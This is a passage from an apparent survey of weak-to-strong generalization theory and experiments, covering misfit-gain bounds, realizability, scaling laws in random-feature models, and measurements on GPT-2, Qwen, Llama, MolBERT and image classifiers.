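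If the strong model has at least as many labels as there are input dimensions, the labels determine all its weights, and it copies the weak model exactly. With fewer labels, it keeps only the part of the weak model's weights that lies in the span of its training inputs. It tends to keep more of the weights along high-variance input directions than along low-variance ones. Dropping the rest removes some of the signal and some of the error, so whether the strong model improves on the weak one depends on which it loses more of.

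The target in this result is linear, so it belongs to the class, and its coefficients are random with equal variance. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the i-th input direction fall as i^(−α). For α between 1 and 2, the strong model improves whenever its number of labels is a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions, provided the number of dimensions is large. For α between 2 and about 2.41, the fraction must also exceed a critical value. With 400 dimensions, α = 2.2 and moderate noise, their theory predicts a threshold of 34 labels, and the threshold in simulations was about 38.

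They then gave the strong model more random features than the weak one. Here the target depends only on the high-variance inputs, and the true labels have no noise. In one setting, the target depends on 20 of 400 inputs, the weak model has 16 features and the strong model has 320. By their formulas, the strong model improves on the weak model with between about 45 and 143 weak labels, and again with more than about 649. In the first range, having few labels filters out some of the weak model's error. In the second, the strong model's 320 features can't express all 400 directions, so its class is too small to copy the weak model.

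If the strong model's width grows without limit, the second range disappears and the first widens to between 40 and 400 labels. A class that contains the weak model can therefore still produce a gain, but not with more than 400 labels.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in ridge regression with random features. Their weak model is linear, with random weights of variance B. The number of weak labels is a fraction γ < 1 of the number of input dimensions. As the strong model grows, the average misfit falls but levels off at B(1 − γ) instead of zero. The strong model approaches its posterior mean teacher, so the average gain also tends to B(1 − γ). With B = 1 and half as many labels as dimensions, both limits are 0.5.

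This result assumes nothing about the target beyond a finite error, so the target need not be in the strong class. However, it has little bearing on learning from a useful supervisor. As the number of dimensions grows, Xu and colleagues keep the total squared size of the weak model's average weights bounded, while that of the random part grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. So in the limit, the weak model's output is almost pure noise. A strong model that always output zero would gain B, which is more than B(1 − γ).

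### Regularization and scaling laws

Wu, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) asked in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* whether the strong model's error can fall faster than the weak model's as the number n of true labels grows. Both models use random features and a ridge penalty, and the developer can choose the strong model's width, penalty and number of weak labels.

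They assume that the target's components shrink according to a power law. The learning rate of the k-th component falls as k^(−α), and the target's squared coefficient falls as k^(−(1+2αr)), so a larger r means a simpler target. If r is above ½, the target belongs to the function space that the features generate at infinite width. If r is below ½, the target lies outside this space, but functions in the space come arbitrarily close to it, which is the non-strict form of realizability.

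For r up to 1, the best possible error is of order n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)), and either model can reach this rate. With α = 2 and r = ½, the exponent is 2/3, so using a thousand times as many true labels reduces the error by a factor of 100. If the weak model achieves the best rate, no strong model trained on its labels can improve on that rate. This is consistent with the quadratic gains of Medvedev and colleagues, because their weak model is too narrow to achieve the best rate, whereas Wu and colleagues allow the weak model's width to be tuned as well.

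The largest improvements occur when the weak model is penalized too little and fits the noise in its labels. Its error may not fall as n grows, but a properly regularized strong model can still reach the best rate by learning from the weak model's predictions. The quadratic limit does not apply here because the weak model is far from the best fit in its class.

When the weak model's error comes mainly from its limited features rather than noise, the strong model can improve the rate only if r is above ½, the strong model is wider than the weak one, and the number of weak labels is limited. With unlimited weak labels, the strong model's penalty no longer matters. The strong model can then improve the rate only by filtering out noise, which requires it to be narrower than the weak model.

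## Measurements in pretrained models

In random-feature models, researchers choose the target and the features, so they can calculate ε. Nobody can write down the target for a task such as judging whether a review is positive, so developers of pretrained models have to estimate ε. They usually train the strong model on true labels and measure its error on new examples. This is the strong ceiling of Burns and colleagues, expressed as an error.

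### Estimating ε from true labels

The error of a model trained on true labels includes ε plus label noise, the effect of a finite sample and any failure of training to reach the minimum. For the earlier curve x + 0.3·x², with a strong model restricted to lines and label noise of variance 0.04, a line fitted to 100 examples has an average error of about 0.049 on new noisy labels. Of this, 0.040 is noise, 0.008 is ε and 0.001 comes from the small sample. A developer who took 0.049 as ε would overestimate it sixfold and conclude that a gain is guaranteed only if the misfit exceeds 0.196, although a misfit above 0.032 is enough.

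Two further measurements can separate the parts of the error. If annotators label some inputs twice, half the mean squared difference between the two labels estimates the noise variance. Training on 50 examples instead of 100 roughly doubles the finite-sample part and raises the error from 0.049 to 0.050, so the finite-sample part at 100 examples is roughly 0.001. Subtracting this and the noise from 0.049 leaves 0.008.

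Optimization error is harder to isolate. A developer who trains only a linear head can make it negligible by training until the loss stops falling. This does not guarantee a negligible error in full fine-tuning, where a different learning rate or number of epochs can change the ceiling. The two methods also have different V, so the same pretrained model can have a different ε for each.

The ceiling error gives an upper limit on ε. The misfit and the gain give a lower one. If the class is convex, the strong model is the exact projection and the gain is smaller than the misfit, the short bound for squared loss rearranges to

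ε ≥ (misfit − gain)² / (4·misfit).

With a misfit of 0.25 and a gain of 0.15, ε is at least 0.01. Label noise adds the same amount to both models' errors, so it cancels in the gain and does not bias this estimate. Imperfect training can bias the estimate, because a strong model that is not the projection may have a gain smaller than its misfit even when ε is zero.

### The strong ceiling as a yardstick

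Burns and colleagues used the ceiling to express how much of the possible improvement weak labels produce. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

In one of their image experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right on 56.6% of ImageNet pictures. A much stronger vision transformer, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. With AlexNet's labels, it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, or 42%. Their language experiments had the same pattern. As Charikar and colleagues note, GPT-4 did better than the GPT-2 model that labelled its data but did not fully reach its own performance with true labels.

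The gap recovered does not measure realizability, because a student that recovers 100% only matches the ceiling, which can be far from the target. The ceiling's error, 25.1% of pictures in this example, is more informative about ε, but it also includes the other sources of error. It is also a misclassification rate, while the misfit theorems concern squared loss or cross-entropy.

### Text and image classifiers

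Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured misfit and gain in the units of their theorem. For text, they used four datasets:

- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- SciQ, which has science exam questions
- CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension that needs common sense
- Amazon Polarity, which has positive and negative product reviews

The weak model was the smallest GPT-2, and the strong models were GPT-2-Medium, GPT-2-Large and GPT-2-XL. The weak model's output layer was fitted to true labels on half of the training data, and the weak model then labeled the other half. Each strong model's head, an average of 100 logistic layers, was trained on these weak labels by minimizing the KL divergence with the strong model's predictions as the first argument. The training included a penalty on large weights and was repeated from 10 random starting points.

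Every strong model had a lower test loss than its supervisor on all four datasets. The misfit rose and the test loss fell from Medium to Large to XL. The misfit can rise with size here because the models learned different features, so their classes are not nested. The larger models' heads evidently reproduced less of the weak model's output, and most of what they left out was error.

In the image experiments, AlexNet was the weak supervisor for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, both with features from DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, a larger misfit again went with a lower test loss, and also with higher accuracy. ViT-B/8's accuracy on ImageNet was higher than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported. On text, accuracies were lower than theirs. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest this is because they trained only the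 heads and because their training objective is not convex, which makes it harder to minimize.

By the theorem, the gain should be at least the misfit, up to an error that shrinks as the number k of averaged layers grows, but the measured gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. To see how much of this shortfall came from k, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the largest strong models with k = 1, 10, 50 and 100. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as k grew and then levelled off. They suspect ImageNet was an exception because it has c = 1,000 categories, so the factor √(c/k) in the error term is still 3.2 at k = 100. Averaging more layers brings the class closer to convex, so a lack of convexity probably explains little of the difference that remains after levelling off.

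Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute a significant part of the remainder to the target lying outside the class. Their evidence is that the strong models had a "non-trivial test loss" even when trained on true labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a realizable problem can also have such a loss. If the correct label for every input is positive with probability 0.9, a model that outputs 0.9 has an ε of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.325. The shortfall is better evidence because label noise cancels in the gain, although imperfect minimization could also have caused some of the shortfall.

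### Replacing the target with the best strong model

To isolate the effect of realizability, Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured the losses of the weak model and the weakly trained strong model against the predictions of the strong model trained on true labels, instead of against the true labels. This target belongs to the strong model's class by construction. Across the text and image datasets, the gain then matched the misfit more closely.

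With the substitution, the question is whether training brought the model closer to what it would have learned from true labels, rather than closer to the truth. Training can bring it closer to one and farther from the other. In the example with two coins, let the target be (1, 0.5) and the weak model (0.6, 0.5), and let the strong model use only the first coin. The strong model learns (0.6, 0) from the weak labels and (1, 0) from true ones.

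| Measured against | Weak model's error | Strong model's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Best strong model (1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Weak supervision made the strong model worse at the task, but the substitute score shows a gain equal to the misfit. The score would show this gain for any target, because projection onto a convex class brings the weak model closer to every member of the class. The closer match therefore shows that training came reasonably close to the projection and that averaging 100 layers made the class convex enough for the inequality to hold approximately. It is not evidence that real gains equal misfits.

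Comparing the two scores is more informative than either alone. For linear heads under squared loss, the gain against the best-in-class function minus the gain against the truth is exactly 2·E[q·r], where q is the part of the weak labels that the strong model drops, r is the part of the target that it can't express, and E[q·r] measures their overlap. The improved match in these experiments therefore suggests that some of what the strong models dropped was correct.

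A model trained on true labels is only an estimate of the best-in-class function. It also has the same features as the weakly trained model and may share some of its training errors, which would make the two look closer than they should. The method is useful for testing the theory but not for deployment, since a developer who can train a model on true labels would deploy that model instead.

### Molecules, essays and reviews

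Charikar and colleagues ran their real-data tests with squared loss and linear heads, which guaranteed convexity. Their strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer that represents each molecule with 768 features and was trained for 100 epochs on descriptions of molecules. The eight weak models had 2 layers and between 8 and 96 features, and were trained for 2 epochs. The tasks came from three datasets of chemical measurements: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water). The researchers averaged the results over three splits of each dataset.

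They also proposed using the theorem to choose which strong model to deploy. Ignoring the error terms, a strong model's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. A developer with several weak models could train a strong model on each one's labels and deploy the strong model with the smallest difference.

| Dataset | Smallest predicted limit | Actual error of that strong model | Lowest actual error of the eight | Misfit minus gain |
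|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.897 | 1.071 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| ESOL | −0.888 | 1.391 | 1.391 | 2.279 |
| FreeSolv | −0.159 | 4.997 | 3.840 | 5.156 |

The last column is the actual error minus the predicted limit. This difference always equals the misfit minus the gain. On Lipop it is about 16% of the strong model's error. On ESOL and FreeSolv it is larger than the strong model's error, which makes the predicted limits negative. A squared error cannot be negative, so the neglected terms were large, as Charikar and colleagues acknowledge.

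The rule picked the best strong model on Lipop and ESOL, but on FreeSolv it picked the fourth best, whose error was 30% above the lowest. The ranking can be useful even when the limit is wrong, provided the neglected terms are similar for all candidates. On Lipop, the neglected terms were small enough that the predicted and measured rankings differed only by swaps between neighbouring models. On ESOL, the weak model with 24 features had the worst predicted limit, but its student had the fourth-lowest error.

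Another weakness of the rule is that it depends on knowing the weak model's error. Measuring that error requires true labels, which could be used to measure the strong models' errors directly.

On Lipop, the actual error exceeded the predicted limit for all eight weak models, by about 0.04 for the one with 8 features and 0.17 for the one with 96. A possible explanation is Li and Cai's formula for linear heads, in which the excess is twice the misfit times β, the share of the dropped part that was correct. β tends to be higher for a better weak model, which is more likely to be right about things that the strong model can't express.

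Finite data is the other likely cause. FreeSolv contains only about 640 molecules, fewer than the 768 weights in the strong model's head, so the head can fit its training labels exactly and still be far from the projection. The tables omit the error of MolBERT trained on true labels, so they do not show how much of the excess came from ε.

Charikar and colleagues also tested models that predict scores from text. They trained the 110-million-parameter BERT to grade essays by English learners on six criteria, using smaller BERT models as supervisors. They also trained a 335-million-parameter French model to rate reviews of public services, using smaller French models as supervisors. They report that gain and misfit were related in largely the same way as in the synthetic and molecular data.

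### Longer training on the same labels

Yao and colleagues compared models trained under weak supervision with strong ceilings on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of pairs in which one response is less harmful than the other. They used separate sets of 4,000 pairs for training on true labels, for weak supervision and for testing. After one epoch of training, a given strong model was more accurate when its supervisor was more capable, in both the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models.

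In the Pythia family, Pythia-70M supervised models of up to 1 billion parameters. The students' accuracy fell with more epochs, as it had in the GPT-2 family. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also fell in both families. Both measures moved towards the supervisors' values, as one would expect if the students were imitating their supervisors more closely.

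GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. Imitation can't explain this, because a perfect copy would have matched the supervisor's accuracy. In the convex theory with unlimited labels, a strong model can do worse than its supervisor only if the target is outside the class. But GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 4,000 labels, so overfitting is a more plausible explanation, and it is the one Yao and colleagues give. A model that has memorized its labels can disagree with its supervisor on new inputs in ways unrelated to the target.

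Training GPT-2-XL on true labels for the same number of epochs would help test this explanation. If its accuracy also fell, the cause would be the length of training rather than the weak labels. A ceiling is a fair comparison only if both models are trained in the same way. If the ceiling model is trained for one epoch and the student for many, damage from overfitting would be mistaken for an effect of weak supervision.

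### Larger students and other training losses

Xu and colleagues extended the measurements to Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives test accuracies after ordinary cross-entropy training on CAI-Harmless and on HH-RLHF, another set of human preferences between responses.

| Supervisor and student | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-7B | 96.45% | 68.45% |
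| Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B | 96.03% | 66.03% |
| Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B | 96.48% | 67.90% |

The larger student was less accurate on both datasets with the same 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. The difference of 0.4 points on CAI-Harmless could be chance with 4,000 test pairs, but the difference of 2.4 points on HH-RLHF is less likely to be. The test loss on Amazon Polarity was also lower for Qwen-7B than for Qwen-14B. Xu and colleagues suggest that an overly capable student may reduce the misfit too far, which limits the gain. This fits the theory for nested classes, in which extra capacity lowers both ε and the misfit. But poor training of the larger model would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require ceilings for both students.

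Xu and colleagues also showed that measured accuracy can depend strongly on the loss function. They moved each label towards 50% without changing which answer it favoured. At the most extreme setting, a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Accuracy dropped rapidly under ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high under reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. The network was the same in both cases, so the drop came from optimization rather than from what the model could express. A ceiling measured with an unsuitable loss would greatly overstate ε.

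On ImageNet the ranking was reversed. With AlexNet supervising ViT-B/8, ordinary cross-entropy gave 66.7% accuracy and reverse cross-entropy 54.6%. A hybrid that uses reverse cross-entropy only for low-confidence labels reached 70.0%, although this was the best of several settings. With the same supervisor and student, the choice of loss changed accuracy by 15 points, almost as much as the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the ceiling in Burns and colleagues' experiment.

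### Misfit without a ceiling

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (April 2026), Osooli, Batool and colleagues applied misfit theory to models that write responses. The weak model was Llama-3.2-3B and the strong model Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning from preferences, which made four combinations. They tested each combination on two datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 5,000 pairs for evaluation.

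Their bound is the triangle inequality for squared loss, which does not require realizability:

strong model's error ≤ (√weak model's error + √misfit)².

A larger misfit raises this limit, whereas it lowers the one in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Like the two-sided bound of Yao and colleagues, this limit can't show that training helped. When both models used reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the published estimates imply a weak error of 0.033 and a misfit of 0.068, which give a limit of 0.194.

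Osooli and colleagues wanted to predict one kind of failure, in which the strong model is confidently wrong on a pair that the weak model is unsure about. These failures made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's errors. The share was higher where the strong model's confidence varied more between repeated trials, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. They call this evidence exploratory because there were so few settings.

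These results provide little evidence about ε or about gains. The estimate of the true reward is the weak model's confidence with the two responses put in the order that humans preferred, so it is not an independent measure of quality. The strong models also favoured the wrong response on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as guessing would. These figures come from a score that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the words of each response, and a model can assign a harmful response a higher probability without rating it as better. Osooli and colleagues' method uses no ceiling model, which they present as an advantage, but this leaves no way to tell whether the near-chance results come from the weak labels, from the training or from a score that would be close to chance even for a model trained on true labels.
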